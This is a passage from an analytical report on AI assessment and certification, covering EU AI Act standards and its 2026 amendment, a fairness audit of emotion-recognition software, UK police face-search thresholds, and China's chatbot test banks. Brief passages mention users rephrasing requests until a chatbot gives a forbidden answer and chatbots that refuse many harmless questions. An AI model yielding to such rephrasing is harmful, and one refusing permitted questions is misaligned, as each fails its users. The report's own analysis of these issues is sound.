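But if the standards leave the levels open, the provider sets them, and it has a commercial interest in where they fall. As under ISO/IEC 42001, two companies could balance the requirements very differently and both follow the standard. Assessors in different countries may also disagree about the same file, and a well-intentioned small provider gets little help with the question it finds hardest. For reasons like these, some specialists want a statistical minimum for performance.

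It seems sensible to leave numerical minimums out of the general standards and add them for particular uses where there is enough evidence. Article 15(2) offers a starting point by requiring the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and methods for measuring accuracy, though it is unclear whether anyone is developing them. In the meantime, providers must state accuracy levels and metrics in their instructions for use, so deployers can at least compare products evaluated with the same tests.

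Outsiders also have trouble following how the standards are developed. In November 2026, Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudswoman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The request matters more if a standard sets a risk level, but even a purely procedural standard determines which evidence providers must collect.

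For biometric systems, finishing the standards will reduce outside scrutiny. Until harmonised standards or Commission specifications exist for the system requirements, a provider must have its system assessed by a notified body. Once they exist, a provider that follows them fully may assess the system itself, even if the standard it follows sets no minimum level of performance.

### The 2026 amendment

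When the European Commission proposed postponing the rules, its reasons included late standards and delays in designating national authorities and assessment bodies. Parliament and the Council adopted the amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 8 July 2026. The European Union published it as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) on 24 July, and it took effect three days later.

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
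|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Regulated products and their safety components | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

A system already on the market when the requirements start to apply to it is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A company that launches a hiring chatbot in November 2027 can therefore avoid the requirements as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. That gives it a reason to put off a redesign that would make the chatbot fairer.

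The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the amendment also changes who assesses some systems. The Commission's AI Office now supervises most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. Other authorities still supervise regulated products, policing and some other areas. If a system under the AI Office needs an independent assessment before sale, the office is responsible for the assessment but must entrust the work to a notified body. A voice assistant that recognises callers' emotions could fall under this rule.

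Notified bodies that already assess regulated products such as medical devices or lifts may also check the AI requirements if they have shown the necessary competence. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. If a product's own law allows self-assessment, adding a high-risk AI component does not by itself require the manufacturer to use a notified body. But if that law allows self-assessment only when the manufacturer follows harmonised standards, the manufacturer must also have applied standards or Commission specifications covering all the AI requirements.

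The amendment moves machinery to a list of sectors in which most of the Act does not apply directly. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must also specify where existing product law protects people at least as well as the AI Act does, so that providers can skip the overlapping requirements. Small and medium-sized companies may use a simplified form for their technical documentation, but it must still cover the elements of Annex IV, including trade-offs.

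The legislators themselves resolved one conflict, between testing for bias and protecting sensitive data. A provider cannot easily test whether a system treats ethnic groups equally without knowing people's ethnicity, which data protection law treats as especially sensitive. The original Act already let providers of high-risk systems use such data to find and correct bias. The amendment extends this permission, under conditions, to other AI systems and to deployers. The use must be strictly necessary, other data (including artificial data) must be inadequate, and the provider must restrict access and delete the data once it has corrected the bias. An assessor can check these conditions much more easily than whether a balance is "appropriate".

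### Changes after the assessment

A high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the intended purpose. If a system continues to learn after sale, changes that the provider specified and documented in advance do not count.

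If a notified body issued the certificate, the provider must report to it any change that could affect compliance. The notified body then decides whether to extend the certificate or require a new assessment. Under self-assessment, the provider also decides whether a new assessment is needed, even though it would have to spend time and money on it.

Ferrario illustrates how hard this judgement can be with a hospital system that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. After an outbreak that mainly affects older people, the provider retrains the model every night for about a month. It also adds a new kind of explanation and fairness constraints to reduce differences by age. Accuracy stays stable, so the provider insists that it is still the same system. Many clinicians disagree, partly because the explanations have become useless for talking to patients' families. The clinicians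 seem to have the better case, because stable accuracy doesn't show that the system still meets the Act's requirements on bias and understandable information.

He argues that a regulator who checked every requirement separately would react to too many small changes. He instead proposes a combined trustworthiness level, such as high, medium or low, that would summarise measures such as accuracy, safety, robustness, fairness and explainability. Changes within a level would not matter, but a fall to a lower level would be a reason to consider a new assessment. Providers would have to disclose and justify how they combined the measures, so that authorities could compare different companies' trade-offs and follow them over time.

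This could suit chatbots, because their developers update them often. But, as with any composite score, a gain in one dimension can hide a loss in another. Ferrario accepts that a temporary decline in one dimension may be "tolerable if others remain high". The invented figures below show what an update to a hiring chatbot might do if the combined level were a simple average and the "high" step began at 85.

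| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 88 | 95 |
| Robustness | 86 | 91 |
| Fairness | 87 | 77 |
| Average | 87.0 | 87.7 |

The average rises and the system stays in the top step, so nothing triggers a new assessment. But fairness has fallen by ten points, and the applicants harmed by this may not benefit from the better overall accuracy. This result also fits poorly with the Act, under which a modification can be substantial because it affects compliance with a single requirement.

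A minimum for each measure would solve much of this problem. If the top step also required at least 80 on every measure, the update would fail on fairness. Ferrario's method could include this rule because he suggests defining the steps with decision trees, which can test one measure at a time. The combined level would then filter out small fluctuations, and the minimums would catch serious losses.

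The same difficulty arises when several versions of a system are on sale at once. Resellers may offer one chatbot under different names, with stricter or looser safety filters. The Act has no test for whether evidence about one version also applies to another. Ferrario would treat two versions as the same if they had the same purpose, set of requirements and trustworthiness level. But a strict version that refuses many harmless questions and a lenient one that answers some dangerous ones could reach the same combined level. An assessor who had tested only the strict version would know little about the harm the lenient one might do.

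## An emotion-recognition system assessed for reliability and fairness

Under the AI Act, providers must choose and justify their own thresholds, and most of the European standards that should help them are still drafts. Research institutes and testing companies have published assessment catalogues that turn general terms such as "fair" and "robust" into questions, measurements and documents. A provider can use a catalogue to structure the record of its choices, but following one creates no legal presumption of compliance.

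Three researchers in Graz, Austria, applied one of these catalogues to software that classifies the emotions on people's faces. They concluded that the software met the criteria for reliability and fairness, even though it misclassified the emotions of people aged 70 or over more than half the time.

### The Fraunhofer catalogue

The Fraunhofer Institute for Intelligent Analysis and Information Systems, a German research institute, published its catalogue in 2021 and an English translation in 2023. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023) divides trustworthiness into six dimensions.

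| Dimension | What the assessor examines |
|---|---|
| Fairness | Whether the system puts people at an unjustified disadvantage |
| Autonomy and control | Whether people know what the system does and can intervene |
| Transparency | Whether users and experts can understand its results |
| Reliability | How often it is right, including with imperfect inputs, and how well it estimates its own uncertainty |
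| Safety and security | Whether a failure or an attack could cause harm |
| Data protection | Whether personal data and trade secrets stay protected |

The maker first rates each dimension low, medium or high, according to how much damage a failure could do. Fairness is rated high for software that decides on visas or loans, medium for software that suggests whom to tag in a photo, and low for software that predicts machine breakdowns. A dimension rated low needs no further work. The maker can never rate reliability low, because if mistakes did not matter, a program that gave random answers would do just as well.

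For each remaining dimension, the maker analyses the risks, sets objectives, and turns them into criteria, measurable where possible. The maker of a loan-scoring system, for example, would identify the groups that might suffer discrimination. It would then choose one of 19 listed definitions of fairness, or justify a different one, and set a target interval for the corresponding measure, such as a gap of at most three percentage points in approval rates. Next it would document what it had done about the data, the model, the surrounding software and monitoring after launch, and report its test results. Finally, it would have to argue from this evidence that the criteria are met. An assessor checks whether the argument is complete and plausible, and can run independent tests for greater assurance.

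Like the draft European standards, the catalogue contains no pass marks, because the right mark depends on the application. Poretschkin and colleagues illustrate this with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a machine translation matches a human one. A German standardisation roadmap recommends at least 35 for social media posts and at least 45 for medical letters.

### How the catalogue treats conflicts

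Conflicts between dimensions come up at the end of the assessment. In the catalogue's example of a loan-scoring system, more personal data could raise accuracy but harm fairness and data protection. A model that experts can interpret may predict less well, and giving staff more ways to intervene may create openings for attackers. The maker must state which requirement it prioritised and justify the choice in light of each dimension's rating. Someone in the organisation that operates the system must then confirm the balance and accept responsibility for the remaining risks.

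The final verdict depends on whether the remaining risks in each relevant dimension are negligible, non-negligible but acceptable, or unacceptable. A single unacceptable risk rules out a verdict of "trustworthy", and a system whose remaining risks are all negligible receives it. If some risks are non-negligible but none are unacceptable, Poretschkin and colleagues allow a positive verdict only if the maker can plausibly show that conflicts between requirements make the remaining risks hard to avoid. The rule therefore combines separate thresholds with a documented trade-off. It is stricter than the AI Act's clause on trade-offs because a maker can't justify these risks by a lack of money or time.

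### A film that changes with the viewer's face

*Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2026) assessed the software behind RIOT, an interactive film. A visitor stands in front of a screen while a webcam records their face, and the story changes according to the emotion the software detects. The software chooses between anger, fear, calm and surprise, so random guesses would be right about a quarter of the time.

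The original software, EmoPy, had failed parts of an earlier assessment by the same researchers, and nobody maintained it any longer. So they reconstructed it as closely as they could to serve as a baseline, then built an improved model.

| | Baseline | Improved model |
|---|---|---|
| Adjustable parameters | About 1,700 | More than 300,000 |
| Original photographs | 20,940 | 23,630 |
| Accuracy | 53.88% | 68.19% |
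| Average confidence | About 27% | 78.7% |
| Accuracy by sex, race and age | Not measured | Measured |

For the improved model, the researchers added a third collection of face photographs. They made ten altered copies of each picture to imitate conditions such as poor light, blur, headscarves and stray hair. They also labelled the faces by sex, race and age using FairFace, a program that estimates these characteristics from a photograph. Mistakes by FairFace would distort the comparison between groups, though probably not enough to explain the largest gap.

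The two accuracy figures are not strictly comparable. The baseline figure comes from validation images, which developers use during training to decide when to stop, while the later figure comes from separate test images. The collection had also gained new pictures and lost half of the original "calm" ones. The improved model is very probably better, because a 14-point rise is large, but some of the rise may come from the different pictures.

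### The results by group

Autischer and colleagues set a minimum accuracy of 60%, which the model met overall. They then broke the result down by group and by type of alteration.

| Test images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All | 68.19% |
| Female faces | 69.78% |
| Male faces | 66.22% |
| Caucasian faces | Nearly 70% |
| Asian faces | 67% |
| African-American faces | 62% |
| People under 70 | Over 68% |
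| People aged 70 or over | 45.61% |
| Blurred images | 54.89% |
| All other alterations | Over 66% |

The assessors judged the gaps of 3.56 points by sex and 7.85 points by race acceptable, and concluded that the model satisfied the catalogue for both dimensions. But two rows in the table fall below 60%.

The problem with older people would hardly have shown in the overall accuracy. If they made up 2% of the test images, misclassifying every one of them would lower the overall accuracy by less than one percentage point. Chance is unlikely to explain their result of 45.61%. The smallest group that can produce that figure is 57 photographs, with 26 classified correctly. Even with so few, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 33% to 58%, which is entirely below the minimum.

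Autischer and colleagues accept this result because they could not find more training photographs of people over 70 and because elderly people are not the installation's main audience. They add that the problem would have to be solved before certification for other uses. The argument about the audience is partly convincing, because a misread face only sends the film in a different direction. But a gallery is open to everyone, and the catalogue lists age as a ground of discrimination. The result also seems inconsistent with the paper's summary, which describes demographic gaps as acceptable "across all tested categories".

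The gap would be a serious obstacle under the catalogue's final rule. A shortage of photographs is a practical problem, and fixing it would not obviously make the system worse in another dimension. An assessor could therefore call the whole system trustworthy only if they rated the remaining risk negligible. That rating might be defensible for an art installation, but the researchers would need to justify it explicitly.

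The weak result on blurred images is easier to defend. Autischer and colleagues point out that whoever sets up the installation can control blur, for example by choosing a suitable camera. Under the catalogue, the maker should define how much blur the system must tolerate and have the software detect images that exceed this limit instead of classifying them. A sentence about focus and lighting in the installation manual would also help.

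### What counts as an acceptable gap

The paper does not explain what makes a gap acceptable. The best and worst results by race differ by 7.85 points, which means roughly a quarter more errors for African-American faces than for Caucasian ones. With a tolerance of ten points, the model would pass on sex and race but fail on age, and with a tolerance of five it would also fail on race. Under the catalogue, the researchers should have set a target interval for the gap and justified it.

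Autischer and colleagues compared only overall accuracy, which can hide differences in the kinds of errors the software makes for each group. Suppose it misread 30% of the faces in each of two groups, but mistook calm for anger in one group and for surprise in the other. Accuracy would be equal, yet the film would respond to the misread members of one group as if they were angry. Comparing how often the software wrongly detects anger in each group would reveal this.

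### Confidence higher than accuracy

A classifier's confidence is the probability it assigns to the answer it chooses. The baseline's confidence averaged 27%, barely above the 25% that would result from rating all four emotions equally likely. Autischer and colleagues regard this as a serious reliability problem that the accuracy figure did not show, and count the rise to 78.7% as an improvement.

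Higher confidence is useful only if it is justified. Under the catalogue, a maker that relies on such estimates should check their calibration, such as whether answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. The improved model is overconfident, with an average confidence about 10.5 points higher than its accuracy. If the installation changed the film only when confidence was above 75%, it would do so on weaker evidence than its designers might think. The model's confidence almost exactly matches its 78.75% accuracy on the training images, which suggests that it did not learn to allow for unfamiliar faces being harder.

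The baseline, by contrast, was underconfident, and was right about twice as often as its confidence implied. Calibration therefore improved, with the error falling from about 27 points to about 10.5. The rise in confidence alone does not show this, because a model that always reported 100% confidence would do even better on the researchers' measure.

### Two dimensions out of six

The initial rating put reliability and fairness at medium risk, along with other dimensions that Autischer and colleagues left out because of time constraints. The omission of data protection and autonomy seems important, because the system films people's faces and changes what they see according to their reactions. Without the omitted dimensions, the researchers could not make the catalogue's final comparison, so the study doesn't show how the catalogue handles a conflict between, say, accuracy and data protection.

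The developers also assessed their own model. They chose the minimum, ran the tests and judged the gaps, and they acknowledge that an independent assessment would provide additional validation. To their credit, they published the unfavorable results along with the code. An assessor with no stake in the model might have accepted the same figures, but would probably have asked where the 60% came from.

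The exercise was still useful because the catalogue's questions led the researchers to discover that the original datasets had no information on race, sex or age, and to consider more than a single accuracy figure. They recommend using the catalogue during development, when there is still time to change the system.

### Why accuracy did not have to fall

Accuracy and fairness may still conflict, even though accuracy rose in the same project that made fairness measurable. The baseline was a very small model, well below the Pareto front, so a larger network, more suitable training and better data could improve it without a trade-off, given more work and computing.

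The study also does not show that fairness improved. Labelling faces makes discrimination visible but does not reduce it, and Autischer and colleagues measured accuracy by group only for the improved model. The baseline's accuracy gaps between groups could have been larger or smaller.

Reliability and fairness could conflict once the easy improvements run out. The developers might give older people's faces more weight in training, which could reduce accuracy on younger faces. They would then have to decide how many extra mistakes about the majority to accept in order to avoid one mistake about an older visitor. More photographs of older people might ease the conflict, but the researchers could not find any.

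### Functional trustworthiness

Some specialists think AI assessment relies too heavily on documentation. In *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023) criticise the draft AI Act for demanding a great deal of paperwork without setting any testable level of quality. They argue that nobody can predict from the training process how a complex model will behave, so the only sound evidence is a statistical test of the finished model.

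Their approach requires the maker to define where and on whom people will use the system, precisely enough that an outsider could draw random cases from the definition. The maker must also set minimum levels for performance, including fairness, based on the risks, and then test the model on fresh cases drawn independently from the defined domain. The IDx-DR trial came close to this, since its designers fixed the thresholds and locked the software before enrolling new patients.

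Nessler and colleagues reject fixed test sets for certification because information about them would eventually reach developers and influence training. They also consider regulating training data futile, since a balanced collection doesn't guarantee a fair model. This conflicts with the Fraunhofer catalogue, under which makers should normally check training data for bias. The emotion study gives each side some support. Only the test of the finished model revealed the 45.61%, but the researchers needed to examine their data to know what to do about it.

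TÜV AUSTRIA, a testing and certification company, has built an audit catalogue on these principles with academic partners. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple example to show why the definition of the domain has to include a sampling method. A factory makes metal parts, 80% of them blue and 20% red, and software checks the paint for scratches. In a random sample of parts, the software can reach 80% accuracy by judging every blue part correctly and every red part wrongly. If half the sample is red, it can reach 80% only by getting at least 60% of the red parts right. A reader therefore cannot interpret the accuracy figure without knowing how the testers chose the sample.

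The number of test cases matters too. Suppose the minimum accuracy is 90% and the software gets 94% right. With 100 cases, a system whose true accuracy is 90% would do at least that well about 12% of the time, so the result is not convincing. With 200 cases, the probability falls to about 3%, and the software passes at the usual 5% level. Schweighofer and colleagues list overly small test sets among the typical mistakes they have found in audits. They also found images from one video in both the training and the test data, which makes a model look better than it is.

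### Testing the system on people over 70

Under this approach, RIOT's domain would be visitors standing in front of the installation's camera. The researchers instead tested the model on photographs from the same collections they had used to train it. The Fraunhofer catalogue also calls for tests of the complete system in real conditions.

Suppose the 60% minimum applied separately to people over 70. The number of test subjects needed from this group depends on the system's true accuracy for them. The figures below assume a 5% risk of passing a system whose true accuracy is only 60%, and roughly an 80% chance of passing one with the accuracy shown.

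| True accuracy for people over 70 | People needed in the test |
|---|---|
| 62% | About 3,700 |
| 65% | About 600 |
| 68% | About 240 |
| 75% | About 70 |

A test with 240 older people would be about the right size if the system worked as well for them as for everyone else. The system would pass with 157 or more correct answers. At its measured accuracy, it would get about 109 right, so it would almost certainly fail. Each picture would have to show a different person, because several pictures of one face are not independent evidence.

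If only one visitor in fifty is over 70, the testers would have to record about 12,000 random visitors to find 240. It would be more practical to recruit older people separately and weight their results correctly when calculating overall accuracy. Nessler and colleagues accept this kind of sampling if the maker can justify it mathematically.

After a failed test, the makers could improve the model, argue for a lower minimum because the harm is small, or exclude people over 70 from the intended audience. Excluding them would be honest only if the installation accommodated them in another way, for example with a version of the film that does not depend on emotion recognition. Functional trustworthiness would require the makers to choose one of these options openly, whereas an average over all visitors let them leave the issue unresolved.

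But someone still has to set the minimums, which Nessler and colleagues call "a most delicate task". If no achievable model meets every minimum, the maker has to relax one, narrow the domain or give up the product. The maker would still need to justify that choice with a documented argument of the kind the Fraunhofer catalogue requires, so the two approaches work better together than separately.

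### Other German schemes and the limits for chatbots

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security has a catalogue, AIC4, for auditing cloud-based AI services. It covers robustness, performance, reliability, data quality, explainability and bias. But according to Poretschkin and colleagues, it neither specifies the requirements for these risks nor explains how to judge whether a system meets them. Another German proposal, from the AI Ethics Impact Group, would grade systems separately on values such as transparency, privacy and justice, much as energy labels grade fridges. Buyers could then see that a system was strong on one value and weak on another, which a single certificate doesn't show.

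None of these schemes is easy to apply to a chatbot. According to TÜV AUSTRIA, the certificate based on the Austrian catalogue so far covers only supervised learning models, which learn from examples with known answers, such as photographs labelled "scratched" or "intact". Schweighofer and colleagues acknowledge that the certificate also lies outside any accredited scheme.

Nessler and colleagues believe statistical testing can work for the first message a typical user sends, but not for users who keep rephrasing a request until they get a forbidden answer.

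They also warn that restrictions on a chatbot's answers can make it less creative, even on topics the restrictions were not meant to affect.

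## UK police face searches: choosing a match threshold

The results of a statistical test apply only to the settings the testers used. Face recognition software reports a match when a similarity score passes a threshold, and its users can change that threshold after the test. In 2024, British police chiefs raised the threshold of a national search system because a test had found bias against women and Black people, among others. They reversed the decision the following month because officers were getting fewer leads.

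### How a face search works

In a retrospective search, an officer starts after an incident with a photograph of an unknown person, perhaps from CCTV, a doorbell camera or social media. The software compares it with about 19 million photographs taken in police custody, gives each a similarity score, and returns the highest-scoring candidates above the match threshold. In live recognition, cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist.

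The software can miss a person who is in the database or return the wrong person. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases missed ones, as with the cut-off in the eye-screening device. It also changes the gap in false matches between demographic groups. If photographs of two different Black women tend to get higher similarity scores than photographs of two different white men, a moderate threshold will exclude nearly all the false matches between the men but not those between the women. A very high threshold will exclude both, so the gap disappears.

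### The 2023 test of live recognition

The National Physical Laboratory (2023), Britain's measurement institute, tested NEC's NeoFace software for London's Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police. According to Computer Weekly, the laboratory found no statistically significant difference in performance between demographic groups at a threshold of 0.60. With a watchlist of 10,000 faces, the software would wrongly flag about one passer-by in 6,000.

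The study's results depended on the match threshold. ID Tech Wire reports one false match at 0.62 and none at 0.64. At 0.58 and below, Black people were significantly more likely than Asian or white people to be falsely matched. South Wales Police cited the study when it resumed using the technology.

The College of Policing, which sets professional standards, advises that live systems should wrongly flag no more than about one person in 1,000 in most situations. This overall limit does not control the gap in wrongful flags between groups. A deployment that scanned 10,000 people and wrongly flagged ten would meet the limit even if all ten were Black.

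### The test of the national database search

Retrospective searches of the Police National Database use different software, Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan ID version 5.5. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes the laboratory's test of this software on photographs of 401 volunteers, mostly actors and film extras, with some police cadets. The researchers mixed these with about 180,000 custody photographs, divided equally between men and women and between Asian, Black and white people. They ran 3,513 searches for volunteers who were in the database and 3,914 for volunteers whose photograph they had left out.

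With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in all but three of the 3,513 searches. But it would also return candidates for everyone not in the database. The table shows what happened when the researchers applied a threshold. In the table, a false match is a search for someone not in the database that returned at least one candidate.

| Threshold | Right person found: Asian | Black | White | False match: Asian | Black | White |
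|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 97.9% | 86.9% | 91.3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 99.2% | 96.8% | 96.9% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0% |
| 0.80 | 99.4% | 99.2% | 98.7% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 0.04% |
| 0.75 | 100% | 99.5% | 99.1% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 2.4% |
| 0.70 | 100% | 99.8% | 99.7% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 11.6% |

No threshold in the table is equally good for all three groups on both measures. At 0.90 there are no false matches, but the software misses 13% of Black people, 9% of white people and 2% of Asian people. At 0.80 it finds nearly everyone, but false matches are far more common for Black and Asian people than for white people. This conflict is technical, unlike the fairness impossibility result, so a better algorithm could reduce both kinds of error.

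At a threshold of 0.80, the false match rate was 3.8% for women and 1.5% for men, but 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. Separate results for sex and ethnicity would not have shown that Black women accounted for most of the false matches among Black people.

### False matches per 10,000 searches

Suppose the police run 10,000 searches for Black people and 10,000 for white people, none of whom are in the database. At the published rates, we would expect these numbers of searches to return a false match.

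| Threshold | Black people | White people | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 550 | 4 | 546 | About 138 to 1 |
| 0.70 | 5,100 | 1,160 | 3,940 | About 4 to 1 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.70 makes the ratio look much better but the difference much worse. A standard that limited the ratio would favour 0.70, even though far more people of both groups would come under suspicion, while one that limited the difference would favour 0.80. The lower threshold also brings little benefit. For every 10,000 searches for people who are in the database, it finds 60 more Black people and 100 more white people.

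The ratio at 0.80 is also very imprecise. The researchers ran roughly 1,600 searches for white people who were not in the database, and 0.04% of those is less than one, so the rate probably reflects a single false match. The expected figure of 550 for Black people has a 95% confidence interval of about 260 to 840. The gap itself is not in doubt, since it was highly statistically significant, but the claim that one group is "100 times" more likely to be falsely matched is only a rough indication of its size.

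The National Physical Laboratory counts a system as equitable if the difference between groups is not statistically significant. At a threshold of 0.85, the differences in false matches were not significant, but the samples were small. In the test, 1.2% of searches for Black women produced a false match, compared with none for white women, and a larger test might well have shown that this gap was real.

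### From the test to the national database

The national database is about 100 times as large as the test database, so it contains many more people who could resemble the person in the photograph. Suppose that, at a threshold of 0.90, one in 10,000 searches of the test database would return a false match on average. The test would then have had about a two in three chance of finding no false matches. If every stored photograph is equally likely to cause a false match, searching the national database would raise the rate to about 1%.

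The demographic mix of the database also affects the number of false matches, because most false candidates come from the same demographic group as the person in the search photograph. The test database had about 30,000 photographs each of Black women and white men. If custody photographs follow the arrest figures that the institute cites, the national database has roughly six times as many photographs of Black women as the test database, but more than 400 times as many of white men. False matches would then rise much more steeply for white men, so the national gap between the two groups could differ considerably from the gap in the test.

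Police photographs from real crimes are often blurred or badly lit, unlike the sharp pictures used in the test. The institute warns that the threshold may need adjusting to image quality.

### Raising and lowering the threshold

*UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by the journalists Wilding and Boffey, draws on documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates British police forces. It reports that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. The council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. The council reversed the decision the following month after forces complained.

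The Home Office's *Summary* (2025), published with the test report on 4 December 2025, does not mention this episode. It says the bias occurs "in a limited set of circumstances" at the operational setting. The Home Office and the council refused to tell the journalists what that setting was. But according to the summary, when the person is in the database, the software finds them in over 99% of searches at that setting. In the institute's results, that rate corresponds to a threshold of roughly 0.80 or lower, where the gaps in false matches are large.

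The police argued that the higher threshold had harmed "operational effectiveness" and that a once-effective tactic now produced results of limited benefit. The Home Office added that trained officers review every result before anyone acts on it. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of face recognition, replied that convenience is a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights. He also pointed out that false matches waste police time.

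Much of the fall from 56% to 14% in searches that returned results may have come from removing false matches. If the institute's rates held in practice, a threshold of 0.90 would find more than nine in ten of the people who are in the database and return hardly anyone else. The right person would then have been in the database in about 15% of searches. The lower threshold could have found the right person in at most that 15%, so in the other 41% of searches it would have returned only wrong people.

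The police may still have lost useful leads, because with poor photographs the higher threshold would reject more correct matches than it did in the test. Forces could find out by recording how many candidates at each threshold turned out to be the right person. The 56% and 14% are only the shares of searches that returned any candidate. Without that record, the council's measure of the downside of reducing bias did not distinguish between losing a suspect and sparing an innocent person.

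### Relying on officers to catch mistakes

The case for the lower threshold depends on officers noticing false matches. The institute did not test whether they do, because it evaluated only the algorithm. The police inspectorate, HMICFRS, later examined how officers used the results and published its findings in November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Facial Recognition Wrongful Arrest Risk, HMICFRS* (2026), some investigators did not know that a match was only intelligence and needed further enquiries. Some checked too little before acting, and in a few cases relying too heavily on a match led to inappropriate action. Staff also submitted photographs that were blurred or contained several faces.

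The safeguard worked less reliably than its designers expected, as with Boeing's assumption about pilots. The inspectors found these failures in only some cases, and forces had reported no wrongful arrests from national database searches by November 2025. That record is weak evidence, because nobody knows how many people the police questioned after a false match. Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group, says the police do not log their use of the searches.

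The system handled 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% of them returned at least one possible match, according to inspectorate figures cited in *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face comparison software. That rate is far above the 14% at the stricter setting, so the police had almost certainly not gone back to that setting.

### What regulators and the government have done

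Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), learned of the bias only shortly before the public did. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the ICO called this disappointing, given its regular contact with the Home Office and the police. The APCC, which represents elected police and crime commissioners, concluded that the police had deployed the technology "without adequate safeguards in place".

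The regulator has since audited five forces and made 107 recommendations, including checks on accuracy and bias. The forces accepted all of them at least in part, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*. Essex Police had already paused live facial recognition because of possible accuracy and bias problems, as the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) reports.

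In response to the test, the police reissued training and guidance, while the Home Office asked for the inspection and bought a new algorithm. The Home Office also had the cheaper option of upgrading the existing software. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* notes that the police were using version 5.5 when version 5.9 was available. Cognitec says its upgrades significantly reduced bias, though the institute's test does not cover the newer version.

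In November 2026 the government announced a law on police face recognition. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) promises a legal code of practice, a watchdog that could seek a court order to stop a force using the technology, and independent testing for bias by age, sex and race. Forces can adopt the new algorithm from 2027.

### Naming the setting in a certificate

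In December 2025 the Home Office wrote that the new algorithm "can be used at settings with no significant demographic variation in performance". Eleven months later it called the algorithm "without bias". The later description leaves out the condition about settings that made the earlier one accurate. The same algorithm could produce biased results if a force lowered the threshold.

A certificate for such a system should therefore name the threshold, the software version, the size and make-up of the database, and the quality of the photographs. It could allow a range of thresholds if the testers had checked both kinds of error across the whole range. Raising the threshold from 0.85 to 0.90, for example, increased the share of Black people whom the Cognitec software missed from about 3% to 13%.

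It should also specify who may change the threshold. Under pressure from forces that wanted more leads, the police chiefs' council could reverse its decision in a month without the data protection regulator knowing about the bias. A better rule would let the police choose any threshold within the certified range, but require the new watchdog's approval and a fresh test before they went outside it. IDx similarly agreed that significant technical changes to its eye-screening device would go back to the FDA. The watchdog would need the results at each setting, including how many matches proved correct, to judge whether the extra leads justified the extra false matches.

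## China's chatbot standard: limits on harmful answers and on refusals

A chatbot can err by refusing harmless questions or by answering ones it should refuse. China's national standard for generative AI sets a numerical limit on each kind of error. Developers test their own systems against these limits before asking the government for permission to launch.

### Filing a service before launch

In July 2023 the Chinese government issued rules for services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public. Article 17 requires providers of services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to carry out a safety assessment and file the service with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In practice, this applies to almost any chatbot open to the public.

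The Guangzhou Municipal Government's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide for local companies, explains how to file a model. The developer assesses its system and submits a safety report, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions, among other documents. It also gives officials test accounts with and without its added content filters. The provincial office reviews the documents and tests the system. If the system fails, the developer revises the system or the documents and resubmits. Once the system passes, the national regulator does its own review and issues a filing number. An application that only calls an already filed model needs a local registration but no safety report.

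Scholars disagree about whether this process is licensing or just registration. Bit Wise's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* quotes both views and draws on interviews with Chinese lawyers in 2024. Angela Huyue Zhang says that many companies only have to register their assessments. Matt Sheehan argues that the process is more like licensing, because officials withhold acceptance until they are satisfied with the model. Sheehan's description seems more accurate, since officials test public chatbots before launch and can keep them offline. One lawyer told Bit Wise that a company can't really fail, because it can always adjust the model and try again. An employee of a Hangzhou company described months of this trial and error, according to The Decoder's *China orders AI companies to align their models with socialist values*.

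### The three tests

The tests first appeared in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), by TC260, a national committee on cybersecurity standards. The State Administration for Market Regulation followed with a national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025, GB/T 45654-2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, so it is not legally binding in itself, but according to its introduction it supports filing and testing. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek helped to draft it, along with universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

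Both documents call for three banks of test questions, with the same numbers.

| Test | Size of question bank | Random sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content of answers | At least 2,000 | At least 1,000 for each grading method | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the chatbot must refuse | At least 500 | At least 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the chatbot must answer | At least 500 | At least 300 | At most 5% refused |

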